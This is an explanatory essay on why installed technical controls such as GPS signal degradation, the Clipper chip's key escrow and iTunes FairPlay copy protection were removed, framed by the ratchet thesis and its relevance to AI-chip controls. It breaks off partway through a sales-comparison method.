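# Technical Controls That Were Removed After Installation, and What They Imply for AI Chips

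## What counts as removing a control, and why is removal thought to be rare?

At midnight on 1 May 2000, the United States stopped adding deliberate error to the public signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS), its satellite navigation network. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that civilian users would be able to pinpoint locations up to ten times more accurately.

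The deliberate error was an installed control, meaning a technical feature or system, already in devices or in operation, that limits or monitors what users can do. Governments and companies have removed other controls, including copy protection on songs from Apple's music store, the American phone-records programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the rule that some video games run only while connected to the publisher's server, and certain limits and identifiers that chipmakers built into processors. A control counts as removed when it stops operating, whether somebody decides to end it or fails to keep it going. These cases are relevant to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence because governments and manufacturers are now placing controls on those chips too, and have proposed more, such as checks on a chip's location.

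### The ratchet claim

Many people expect such controls to stay for good. The ratchet claim, stated broadly enough to cover technology, is that powers and controls adopted for a special reason tend to stay after the reason has gone. It is named after a toothed wheel that turns freely in only one direction. In 1961 the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found that British public spending rose in this way after periods of crisis. The economic historian Robert Higgs developed a general account of the pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), focusing on the growth of the US federal government through two world wars and the Great Depression. According to Higgs's *Government Growth*, wartime powers tended to become lodged in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, which fed further growth in peacetime. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

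The claim allows for removal. Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, divided each episode into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and normal growth again. During retrenchment, government gives up a good part of what it took. The pattern is a ratchet because government still ends up larger than it would have been on its old path and stays above that path indefinitely. The United States after 1945 roughly fits the model. The government quickly dismantled much of its system of wartime controls, as the Independent Institute notes in its summary of *Crisis and Leviathan*, but it kept a very effective income tax, and in 1948 Congress passed a new draft law. Removing a control therefore does not by itself refute Higgs. One also has to compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had installed the control.

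Higgs agreed with the usual explanation that the retrenchment stops short because officials and their clients defend the programmes they live on, but he thought it insufficient because it does not account for changes in court doctrine and in the laws that bind private business. He put more weight on what people learn while a control is in force. Administrators improve their procedures, so the control becomes less burdensome. Citizens who had heard dire warnings see that elections still take place on schedule, and they discount the next warning. Some people find careers in the new apparatus, while hardly anyone learns how to manage without it. Higgs also argued that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands hide their cost. For example, a conscript's low pay conceals what the army would have had to offer a volunteer. The same could hold for a restriction inside a device,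 since the buyer seldom sees a separate price for it.

The evidence for the ratchet is mixed. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After he adjusted for war-related spending and serial correlation (the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last), only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression remained clear, and both were closely associated with a general change in the growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century. This weakens the claim about spending more than the claim about authority, which was Higgs's main concern. A technical control can reach millions of people at almost no cost to the state's budget.

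Government agencies offer a closer test, and they seem to end more often than political scientists long believed. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of the 421 US agencies he examined had gone, which seemed to confirm that agencies almost never ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman had looked at the agencies in existence in 1923 and in 1973, and so had missed every agency that began after the first date and ended before the second. Lewis listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. (He gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.) Political turnover was one of the main causes, since an agency was more likely to end when its opponents gained power.

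Lewis's result is weaker evidence against the ratchet than his headline number makes it look. He counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, place and function, even if its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. Agencies end quite often, but Lewis himself accepted that the federal government rarely gives up an authority once it has legislated for it.

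### How technology could hold a control in place

Economists have a separate account of why technical choices persist. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A small early lead, perhaps due to chance, attracts more adopters, and the economy can become locked in to a technology that is not the most efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives railway gauge as an example, because a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. The political theorist Winner argued in *Do Artifacts have Politics?* that once a society has built a choice into equipment, investment and habit, it has lost most of its original freedom to choose otherwise.

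The most mechanical of these reasons is sunk cost, money that no later decision can recover. Suppose a control costs 10 units to install, 2 to run and 1 to remove. A sponsor who calculates correctly will install it only if the benefit exceeds 12. After installation, removing it saves only 1 (the running cost of 2 minus the removal cost of 1), so the sponsor will keep it if the benefit exceeds 1. The gap between the two thresholds is always the installation cost plus the removal cost. It is smaller for software that one update can disable than for a circuit in silicon. If buyers bear the running cost, the sponsor has no financial reason to remove the control unless buyers can put pressure on it.

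Removal is also thought to be rare because people come to depend on controls. A company that tracks its computers by their processors' serial numbers will object when the manufacturer proposes to drop the numbers, whatever their original purpose. Officials also find new uses for controls. Customs officers might want a location check to catch smugglers, and once it works, police or tax authorities may ask for its results. A writer for the economics site Econlib sees the ratchet in the growth of federal surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

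Arthur's mechanism fits the product better than it fits the control, however. A copy of a song doesn't become more valuable because other people's copies are restricted too. Users are locked in to the music player, phone or games console, and the restriction comes with it. A sponsor can sometimes remove the restriction and keep the product, which is far easier than relaying a railway. Some controls do become more valuable as they spread. For example, a lock that makes stolen phones useless protects each owner better if thieves expect every phone to have it.

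### Four kinds of removal

The longer these forces have been at work, the more a removal counts against the ratchet claim. A switch-off, the removal of a control from devices already in use, counts most. The end of the GPS error is an example. By the time of a switch-off, the sponsor has paid for the installation, users have adapted, and officials have had a chance to find further uses for the control.

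In a discontinuation, the maker leaves a control out of new products while old ones keep it. In September 2007 the US government announced that it would buy the next generation of navigation satellites, GPS III, without the feature that produced the error, as its page *Selective Availability* explains. Discontinuation is easier for a sponsor, who need not change any device in the field, but it is slow, because the control remains until the last old device goes out of use. In hardware it is also harder to reverse than a switch-off, because a missing circuit cannot be turned back on.

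The difference between these two matters to people who buy music, films and games with digital rights management (DRM), which is software or hardware that restricts copying or use of purchased content. A typical DRM system scrambles the file and lets only an approved account or device unscramble it. A shop that starts selling unscrambled files has discontinued DRM, but its earlier customers may still need its server to approve each new computer. If the shop then shuts down that server, part of the control has stopped running, but those customers can no longer move their purchases to a new computer. Removal has to mean that the restriction ends, and shutting down a server may tighten it instead.

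The scrambling is encryption, and it is undone with a key, a number that determines how the scrambling is done. A key of *n* binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra digit doubles the work of trying them all. Anyone with a copy of the key avoids that work, which is why disputes about encryption are so often about who keeps the copies.

One such quarrel was over the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls, with officials holding copies of the keys. The government gave up the scheme before the chip had spread widely, which makes it an abandonment. Few people had bought the chip, so few depended on it, and officials had no stream of intercepted calls to lose. An abandonment is evidence about how a control can fail to take hold, but it is weak evidence about a control already installed in millions of devices.

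A lapse happens when the legal power behind a control expires because nobody renews it. Usually the law contains a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature acts. The clause means that supporters need a majority to keep the law, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed in this way in 2020. Because a lapse needs no decision, it does not by itself show whether legislators judged the power worthless or wanted to keep it but failed to agree on terms.

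A deadline doesn't guarantee that a measure will end, either. National emergencies in the United States expire each year unless the president continues them. President Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979 over the hostages in Iran. Iran released them in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Becky Little (2025) on the History Channel's website. Presidents do sometimes end emergencies. An executive order ended the one over Iraq, which dated from 1990, in July 2004, according to the Brennan Center's 2026 list of declared emergencies.

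### Legal power and technical machinery

A legal power is the right to use a control, and the machinery is the circuits, software, databases and staff that carry it out. Either can outlast the other, or outlast the decision to use the control. After May 2000 the government no longer degraded the GPS signal, but its satellites could still do so, and civilian users had to rely on its promise not to. In *Selective Availability*, the government states that buying satellites without the feature would make the 2000 decision permanent and remove a source of uncertainty for users worldwide.

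Export controls outlasted the statute that authorized them. The Export Administration Act of 1979, under which the United States licensed sensitive exports, expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency over the expiry and kept the regulations running under a separate law on emergency economic powers. Congress passed a new export-control statute in 2018, but the emergency continued, now tied to certain sanctions powers. The president extended it in August 2025 in the Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025), and a year later the U.S. House of Representatives printed a further continuation under the same title. Exporters who needed a licence before the Act expired still needed one afterwards, so counting expired statutes would wrongly record this case as a removal.

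Four facts about a case therefore matter most: how many devices carried the control, who could end it, who bore the expense or annoyance, and whether that was the same party that could end it. The number of devices shows whether sunk cost and dependence had any chance to build up. Who could end the control matters because some controls need only a company's decision or a president's signature, while others need a vote. Lewis expected agencies that rest on a statute to be harder to abolish for this reason, and because they can cultivate allies on congressional committees.

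The last fact, and the easiest to miss, is what replaced the control. If a publisher drops its own check on players because the console now performs an identical one, the publisher's control is gone, but players are as restricted as before. A full set of these facts can show which of the forces behind the ratchet were present and what overcame them, but not how often removal happens, because a collection of removals leaves out the controls that stayed.

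## Why was the Clipper chip abandoned?

The Clipper chip was the US government's response to the Telephone Security Device 3600, which AT&T announced in 1992. The device was a one-pound box that sat between a telephone and its handset. If both people on a call had one, pressing a button encrypted the conversation. The first model used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had published, with 56-bit keys.

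Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the scheme became public, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use AT&T's encryption device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes ciphers for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative that officials could still wiretap. AT&T agreed to build it into the device, and the government agreed to buy a large number. AT&T then recalled the original models, which used the DES cipher, and they soon disappeared from the market.

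The plan for the Clipper chip predates Bill Clinton's administration, which became known for it. In November 1992, under President George H. W. Bush, the attorney general withdrew from the matter and left the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to deal with AT&T. FBI officials briefed Clinton's White House on 26 January 1993, six days after he took office, and the White House announced the chip on 16 April.

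### How officials would have recovered a conversation

The chip ran Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, which allowed about 16.8 million times as many possible keys as DES. The FBI saw this strength as a selling point. The government kept copies of the keys, an arrangement known as key escrow.

The copies of the keys were made at the same time as the chips. William Sessions, then the FBI's director, described the planned procedure in a briefing to the White House, *Clipper Encryption* (1993). Two parties would each generate a random 80-digit number on a separate laptop and carry it on a floppy disk to a secure room at Mykotronx, the company that designed the chip. A computer there would combine the two numbers and use the result to create a different permanent key for each chip, called its unit key. Staff would then destroy the disks. The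 Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, later obtained the briefing under the Freedom of Information Act and published it in *The Clipper Papers* with long passages blacked out.

Two federal agencies would each hold one share of every unit key. The shares combine by exclusive-or, which compares two strings of binary digits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 combine to make 1101. Someone who has only 1011 learns nothing about the key, because the missing share could combine with it to make any four-digit key.

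At the start of a call, the two boxes agreed on a session key, a number used only for that call. Each chip then sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, a short block of data containing the chip's serial number, a check value, and the session key encrypted with the unit key. The chip encrypted the whole block with a family key common to all compatible devices. To stop users from leaving the field out, the designers made the receiving chip decrypt nothing until it had accepted a valid field.

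To listen to a call, an agent with a court order would have recorded it together with the access field, then used the family key to decrypt the field and read the chip's serial number. The agent would have given that number to the two agencies, and each would have returned its share of the unit key. The agent would then have combined the shares, used the unit key to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the conversation.

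This design relied on the key holders to keep the unit keys safe and release them only when the law allowed. A session key can decrypt only one call, but a unit key can be used to decrypt every call its device ever makes, including old calls that were recorded. Sessions warned that losing the list of keys would shut out lawful wiretappers, while a thief who copied it could listen to calls on every Clipper telephone. According to his briefing, the agencies would release a share only under a court order or another authority in the wiretap laws, such as the emergency provision, but users could not check that officials would follow this rule.

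### What it cost and who bought it

A blank Clipper chip cost $16 and a programmed one $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. But the finished device cost the government about $1,000, which Sessions pointed out was half of what the FBI paid for its existing secure telephones. He expected to spend about $9 million on 9,000 devices and thought the most likely source was a Justice Department fund of money from seized property.

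The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper devices, hoping to start a market. By the autumn of 1995 AT&T had sold about 17,000 encryptors of all models, so the FBI accounted for more than half. Most of the others were an export version with a weaker cipher and no Clipper chip, which went to Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries. According to Crypto Museum's *AT&T TSD-3600-E*, AT&T made five models in the same case between 1992 and 1996, and only two contained the chip. No other company released a full product based on the chip.

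Even the FBI's purchase did not put many Clipper telephones into use. Blaze wrote in a photograph caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* (2008), that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. The escrow system, which officials had planned for a far larger market, was also expensive for so few users. Senate testimony put the cost of the two key-holding agencies at $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Spread over the FBI's 9,000 devices, the annual cost comes to almost $1,800 each, more than the device's purchase price.

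Private buyers had little reason to want the chip. The government received 320 letters about its proposal to make the chip a federal standard, and all opposed it except those from one manufacturer, one professor and some agencies that had no comment. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994 and stressed that it was voluntary. This reassured few critics, because a voluntary standard seemed useless against criminals unless the government also banned the alternatives. In September 1994, FBI director Louis Freeh said he would ask Congress for such a ban if wiretappers began to encounter encryption they could not read. He said this weeks before Congress passed CALEA, a law requiring telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps. The White House disowned his remark.

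### Export rules as a lever

The government's stronger tool was export law. American law put no limit on the encryption that people could use inside the United States, but it classed cryptography as a munition, and the State Department had to approve each export and know who the customer was. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why these rules also weakened encryption within the country. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have made a stronger version for Americans, but two versions cost more than one and had to work with each other, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

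In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month. Clipper was meant to be an attractive alternative, because a manufacturer that accepted key escrow could export a far stronger cipher.

When manufacturers did not take up the chip, officials looked for a form of escrow that did not need special hardware. In July 1996 the White House announced a version called key recovery, in which trusted private companies, instead of federal agencies, would hold the keys. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history based partly on interviews, quotes a White House official's recollection that the administration marketed key recovery as something everybody would want, because people lose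 their keys. That argument is good for stored files, which are lost if the only key is lost, but poor for telephone calls, because users have no need to decrypt a call that has ended.

In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore added an incentive for companies to adopt key recovery. For two years they could export products with 56-bit keys, such as DES, after a single government review if they promised to build key recovery into future products. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. The government would grant the export licences for six months at a time and could refuse to renew them if a company made too little progress on key recovery. After the two years, companies could export products with keys longer than 40 bits only if those products had key recovery.

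Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, formed an alliance that month to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty. It is unclear how many of them intended to deliver it. In September 1997, RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in The New York Times that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. The incentive to develop key recovery also weakened in July 1998, when a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built for about $250,000 found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

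The scheme also needed support from foreign governments, because foreign companies were unlikely to buy a product whose keys were available only to the US government. American officials sought that support in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. France backed them, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. Britain was sympathetic until a Labour government took office in 1997. Japanese delegates asked what would stop criminals from using their own encryption. The OECD's guidelines, published in the spring of 1997, did not endorse escrow and left the development of encryption largely to the market. That October, the European Commission argued that people who feared monitoring might stay offline, which would hold back electronic commerce.

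According to Jarvis and Martin, the administration dropped key escrow at about this point, in late 1997. The chip had been a commercial failure since at least 1995. The export rules remained in place until after the administration dropped escrow. Gore announced their relaxation in September 1999, and the new rules came out on 14 January 2000. Officials now considered whether the customer was a government and whether the product was an ordinary retail one or made to order, and key length was no longer a major test for export. Diffie and Landau report that industry regarded the change as a victory.

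### Why the government gave up

Jarvis and Martin concluded that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers was most likely the decisive reason the Clipper chip was abandoned. They found that three other pressures mattered much less: the spread of cryptographic knowledge outside government, lawsuits against the export rules, and disagreement in Congress. They approached 55 people between October 2020 and March 2021 and list 11 as interviewed.

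Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's committee on encryption from 1993 to 1997, called industry the strongest voice and the biggest factor in Clipper's abandonment. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and publicly defended Clipper, also put industry at or near the top. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, did not believe there was a single cause, but he remembered everybody understanding that the scheme would fail if companies refused to make the products. In 1993 a software trade association had already counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. By late 1997, McConnell recalled, officials were asking why they should hold American companies back when the technology had already spread.

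It is less certain whether escrow would have driven away American companies' foreign customers. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis that nobody had examined the claim closely. A company might have sold telephones in Turkey with the keys held there, under Turkish court orders, but nobody in industry wanted to try it, and nobody would have trusted the NSA's opinion of the market. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer who worked on the issue at a civil liberties group, said it had become almost impossible to change people's minds about the claim, whether or not it was true. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what officials believed than of what buyers would have done.

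The spread of cryptography outside government mattered less to Clipper's abandonment than expert criticism of escrow did. Philip Zimmermann's free program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) put strong encryption on the internet in the early 1990s, and it spread abroad despite a customs investigation. But the interviewees remembered PGP as too hard for ordinary people to use, and McConnell called it background noise in policy discussions. Baker said that the NSA worried little about amateurs and small companies because it expected their software to contain mistakes it could exploit. In May 1997 a group of prominent cryptographers argued that key recovery would be costly, insecure and beyond what anybody knew how to build. Dempsey thought that after their report the government could no longer ask people to trust it on technical matters. Blaze had published a flaw in 1994 that would have let users keep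 Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access, but no interviewee called it decisive, and the policy continued for another three years.

The lawsuits had mixed results while the policy lasted. In 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel in California ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, in a case Daniel Bernstein brought to publish his own encryption program. A judge in Washington had dismissed a similar claim by Phil Karn, who wanted to export a disk of code already printed in a book. McConnell said the briefing papers his committee sent to senior officials and the president never mentioned the cases as relevant to escrow, even though the Justice Department reviewed the papers.

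Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's information assurance directorate, thought the court rulings were the main driver. He believed that public anger over privacy was behind them, and that it was so strong the administration saw no way to continue. Marc Rotenberg, who co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also believed the rulings had influenced the decision. George was the only interviewee to dismiss industry's role, and Jarvis and Martin question whether he could see its lobbying from his part of the NSA. That is a fair doubt, but it applies to others too, such as Baker, who left the agency in 1994, three years before the end. Baker thought the privacy groups mattered because they were allied with industry and would have been much weaker alone.

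The study has other limits, some acknowledged in the paper. The interviews took place more than twenty years after the events. Former officials may still be bound by secrecy rules or wish to protect their reputations, and campaigners and lobbyists have an interest in crediting their own efforts. Bidzos, for example, credited the lobbying network he had helped to organise. The interviewees include nobody who held elected office and nobody from the FBI's staff, although the FBI was the scheme's most determined supporter.

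The evidence for ranking Congress low is particularly thin. Jarvis asked interviewees an open question about the main cause, then specific questions about industry, private cryptographers and the court cases. His printed list has no specific question about Congress, so it is not surprising that they said little about it. Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields had argued in 2003 that the White House withdrew because it knew Congress would otherwise act. No bill on either side became law in the 1990s, which weakens their argument for 1997. It weakens it less for 1999, when a bill to loosen the export rules had passed five House committees and was heading for a vote. The administration then announced changes with much the same effect, which let it keep control of the details.

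Blaze considers cost fundamental, though it was not among the four pressures. In the 1990s, companies could increasingly add encryption to a product in software, at almost no cost per copy. Clipper required every maker to buy a special chip instead, and Blaze believes the market would never have accepted this even if people had trusted the government with their keys. His account fits the sales figures well, but it cannot explain the failure of key recovery, which needed no special chip and for which companies were offered a real reward. Most likely, cost and distrust had caused the chip to fail by about 1995, and fear of losing foreign sales, heightened by the OECD and the European Commission, stopped the government from replacing it with software.

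The control may also have been less urgently needed than its sponsors claimed. Denning recalled that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. A decade after the rules were loosened, Blaze cited the government's latest annual report on wiretaps. Police had encountered encryption in six of that year's 3,194 taps, and it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures leave out any taps that investigators did not attempt because they expected to hear nothing useful, but they are far from the disaster the FBI had predicted. The FBI's director and his successors still pressed for access to encrypted data.

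### How far the case counts against the ratchet

The Clipper chip is weak evidence against the ratchet claim because it was never widely used. Perhaps ten thousand were installed in telephones, most of which sat in a storeroom, while the United States had hundreds of millions of telephones. Officials and the public had no chance to begin the learning that Higgs describes. The administration could also abandon the chip without a vote in Congress, since the standard was voluntary and no statute required it.

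The export rules are a better test. They grew out of early Cold War controls, and by the 1990s they affected the encryption in software used all over the world. Police and intelligence agencies relied on them. Bidzos recalled Clinton telling him in late 1997 that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. Two years later the administration loosened the rules anyway, though it did not repeal them. Companies could now generally sell strong encryption abroad, but weak export ciphers stayed in software for years.

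The Clipper chip was abandoned partly because the export rules on encryption had begun to hurt the government as a buyer of software. The armed forces wanted to save money by using ordinary commercial software, but companies that could not export strong encryption often left it out of their products entirely. Foreign competitors were willing to supply the strong encryption that American companies could not export. The agencies that valued the control most did not have the final say, which belonged to the White House. Reinsch recalled that the FBI's director never accepted the argument for letting American products compete abroad.

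## Why did Apple and the record labels stop selling copy-protected music?

On 6 January 2009 Apple announced the end of copy protection on the songs in its iTunes Store. The store had sold more than six billion songs with digital rights management (DRM), according to Streaming Media's *iTunes Music Store Goes DRM-Free*, so this control, unlike the Clipper chip, was in everyday use. The major record labels had asked for DRM and could decide when to give it up, whereas the FBI had no such power over the rules on encryption exports.

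### How FairPlay tied songs to Apple

Apple had to license the music it sold, mostly from Universal, Sony BMG, Warner and EMI. In the open letter *Thoughts on Music* (2007), Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote that these four companies controlled the distribution of over 70 per cent of the world's music. They feared online copying and would license their songs only if Apple protected them, so Apple used a DRM system called FairPlay.

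FairPlay encrypted each song, and Apple had to hide the key on a machine the buyer controlled. A buyer could authorise up to five computers to play the songs bought on an account, and could copy them to any number of iPods. Other companies' portable players could not decrypt the songs.

The secret keys that copy protection relies on do not stay secret for long. When outsiders worked out FairPlay's secrets, Apple had to change the software in the store, on customers' computers and in the iPods. Its contracts with the labels gave it only a few weeks to do this, after which a label could withdraw its entire catalogue.

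The system also worked against rival shops. An iPod could play unprotected files in common formats such as MP3, but the only protected songs it could play were Apple's. *Re-thinking Steve Jobs’ Thoughts on Music, 8 years later* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014) reports that Rod Schultz, a former Apple engineer, wrote a FairPlay module that stopped iTunes playing songs from competitors' stores. A label that insisted on DRM could therefore reach iPod owners online only through Apple. In early January 2007 Apple had 85 per cent of online music sales in the United States (Los Angeles Times, *Jobs to DRM*, 2007). The labels wanted to charge more for hits, but Apple sold every song for 99 cents.

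The labels might have escaped their dependence on Apple if it had licensed FairPlay to other shops and makers of players, but Jobs refused. He argued that the secrets would leak if many companies knew them, and that Apple could not repair a leak quickly if other companies controlled some of the devices. Apple had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the labels' own contracts required it to repair leaks within a few weeks, which gave it a respectable reason to keep FairPlay to itself.

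### The Jobs letter and the pressure from Europe

In his letter, published on 6 February 2007, Jobs wrote that Apple would switch to unprotected songs at once if the four labels allowed it, and that every iPod ever made could play them. He also denied that FairPlay locked customers in. By the end of 2006 Apple had sold 90 million iPods and 2 billion songs, or 22 per iPod. The most popular iPod held 1,000 songs, and research had found that the average iPod was nearly full, so songs from the iTunes Store made up less than 3 per cent of its contents.

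That average is a poor guide to the customers who had the most to lose. Some iPod owners had bought nothing from the store, while someone who had bought 300 songs had spent almost $300 on music that no other company's player could play. Jobs also divided by every iPod ever sold, including broken and replaced ones, which lowers the average.

Jobs's argument about piracy was stronger. In 2006 online stores sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs, while the record labels themselves sold more than 20 billion unprotected songs on CD, which anyone could copy and put on the internet. The labels' defenders replied that protection would become more important once downloads overtook CDs. Jobs's figures covered only one year, so they could not show whether this was right.

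Consumer authorities in Europe had meanwhile taken up the complaint about lock-in. About two weeks before the letter, Norway's consumer authority concluded that FairPlay broke the country's rules on interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together) because it tied songs to one company's players. Stereophile's *Is This the End of Copy Protection?* mentions the finding as one possible reason for the letter. The blogger John Gruber, quoted in padawan.info's *Steve Jobs Thoughts on Music* (2007), also counted France and Germany among the hostile governments. He read the letter as both an answer to those governments and a challenge to the labels.

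Jobs told his European critics to press the labels instead. Universal belonged to a French company, EMI was British, and half of Sony BMG belonged to a German company. Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns on copyright and technology, also noticed this attempt to shift the blame.

The European authorities gave Apple a reason to want unprotected songs, but they probably did not decide the outcome. They were asking Apple to open its system, which it could have done by licensing FairPlay to competitors and keeping the protection. Selling unprotected songs met the same complaint without sharing FairPlay. Most of the labels also first gave up DRM in an American store, where Norwegian rules did not apply.

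### EMI, Amazon and the bargain of January 2009

EMI moved first, and on 2 April 2007 Apple (2007) announced that it would sell EMI's whole digital catalogue without DRM for $1.29 a song. The protected versions stayed on sale at 99 cents. The more expensive version also had better sound, encoded at 256 kilobits per second instead of 128, so the extra 30 cents paid for both higher quality and the absence of DRM. EMI said its research found that people would pay more for music that worked on any player, according to MacRumors' *Apple/EMI Press Conference Coverage [Event Over]* (2007). Sales began on 30 May, when Apple (2007) also let customers upgrade EMI songs they already owned for 30 cents each, or $3 for most albums.

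Barney Wragg, the EMI executive responsible for the April announcement, later gave his reasons in an interview for Zhang (2014), *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*. He said that DRM made music cumbersome for customers and that no form of it could stop flagrant piracy. He recalled that the other labels stopped inviting him to the industry's committee and board meetings. Warner's chief executive, Edgar Bronfman Jr., argued publicly that intellectual property deserved some protection.

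Jobs predicted that more than half the songs on iTunes would be available without DRM by the end of 2007. The labels were ready to drop DRM by then, but they chose to do it at Amazon, which had opened a store that autumn selling only unprotected MP3 files. Stereophile's *Warner Music Group Joins Amazon's DRM-Free Download Store* reported Warner joining around the end of the year, with no word on whether it would offer the same files on iTunes. On 10 January 2008 Amazon (2008) announced that Sony BMG would follow later that month, which would make Amazon the only retailer with unprotected songs from all four majors, while Apple still had only EMI's.

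Reporters at the time readily saw the commercial logic. BetaNews' *The era of DRM fades further with Sony BMG's switch* (2008) pointed out that iPod owners could now buy music elsewhere and play it on their iPods. A New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *Sony Announces DRM-Free Music at Amazon*, described a growing industry effort to nurture an online rival to Apple. For another year the three labels kept FairPlay on the songs they sold through Apple. It could hardly have protected those songs from piracy, since anyone could buy an unprotected copy from Amazon and share it. But it made Apple's product worse than Amazon's, which gave Apple a reason to negotiate.

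The settlement came in January 2009. Apple gave up the single price and the labels gave up the lock. Apple's *Changes Coming to the iTunes Store* (2009) set out the terms:

- Universal, Sony BMG and Warner joined EMI in selling unprotected songs. Eight million of the store's ten million songs were available at once, and Apple promised the rest by the end of March.
- From April, songs would cost 69 cents, 99 cents or $1.29, depending on what the labels charged Apple. Most albums would still cost $9.99.
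- Customers could upgrade songs they had already bought for 30 cents each, or 30 per cent of the album price.

*Want to Copy iTunes Music?* (Stone, 2009) described the new prices as Apple's concession in return for the end of DRM. The labels had wanted them for years, hoping to earn more from hits and make older songs more attractive. Stone expected most songs to fall to 69 cents, but Phil Schiller, the Apple executive who presented the changes, said that most would stay at 99 cents, according to Streaming Media. Either way, most unprotected songs would cost no more than protected ones had, though the biggest hits and newest songs would cost 30 cents more.

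### Who could have blocked it

Each label could block unprotected sales only for its own songs, so the other labels could not stop EMI from selling its music without copy protection. Apple could not drop FairPlay unilaterally, because the labels could then have withdrawn their music. It also could not stop Amazon from selling unprotected songs. The change required no legislation, and nobody had to replace a device because existing iPods already played unprotected files.

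Apple could have blocked only the final bargain, by insisting on 99 cents a song and continuing to sell protected songs while Amazon sold unprotected ones. Its large lead in sales might have let it hold out for some time, but it is unclear how much of that lead it expected to lose.

In a 2012 paper quoted by Elmer-DeWitt, Schultz argues that the labels ended DRM out of fear, because they considered unlocked songs a lesser evil than songs locked to Apple's players. He suspects that Jobs already knew where the industry was heading and wrote the letter to take the credit. Press coverage from the time gives this a little support. On 23 January 2007, two weeks before the letter, MacDailyNews, an Apple news site that later reprinted it, ran a headline about major labels considering a future without DRM. But Schultz worked as an engineer at Apple and did not negotiate for a label, and he offered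 his view of Jobs's motive as speculation.

His explanation fits Universal, Sony BMG and Warner well, because they gave unprotected songs to Apple's rival first and made Apple wait. It fits EMI poorly, because a label whose main aim was to weaken Apple would hardly have launched its unprotected catalogue in Apple's own shop. Wragg's reasons, customer convenience and the failure to stop piracy, are more plausible for EMI. The four labels probably dropped DRM for partly different reasons, and they could do so because its burden had shifted to them. DRM had begun as a nuisance for buyers and a maintenance job for Apple, but by 2007 it was weakening the bargaining power of the labels, who could end it.

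Customers also challenged FairPlay in an American court, but the trial took place in December 2014, nearly six years after Apple stopped selling protected songs. Lawyers for some eight million iPod buyers sought $350 million, which could have tripled under the law, arguing that FairPlay had shut out competing music systems and so raised the price of iPods. The jury found for Apple.

### Did unprotected music sell better?

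Because EMI dropped DRM about two years before the other majors dropped it on iTunes, Zhang could compare its sales with theirs. She used monthly American sales figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists from all four majors. The albums all came out before EMI's change, so no label had timed their release to fit it. To measure online sales, she counted every ten individual songs sold as one album, as the industry usually does.

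Her method, known as difference-in-differences, takes the change in EMI's sales and subtracts the change at the other labels over the same period:

effect = (EMI after − EMI before) − (others after − others before)

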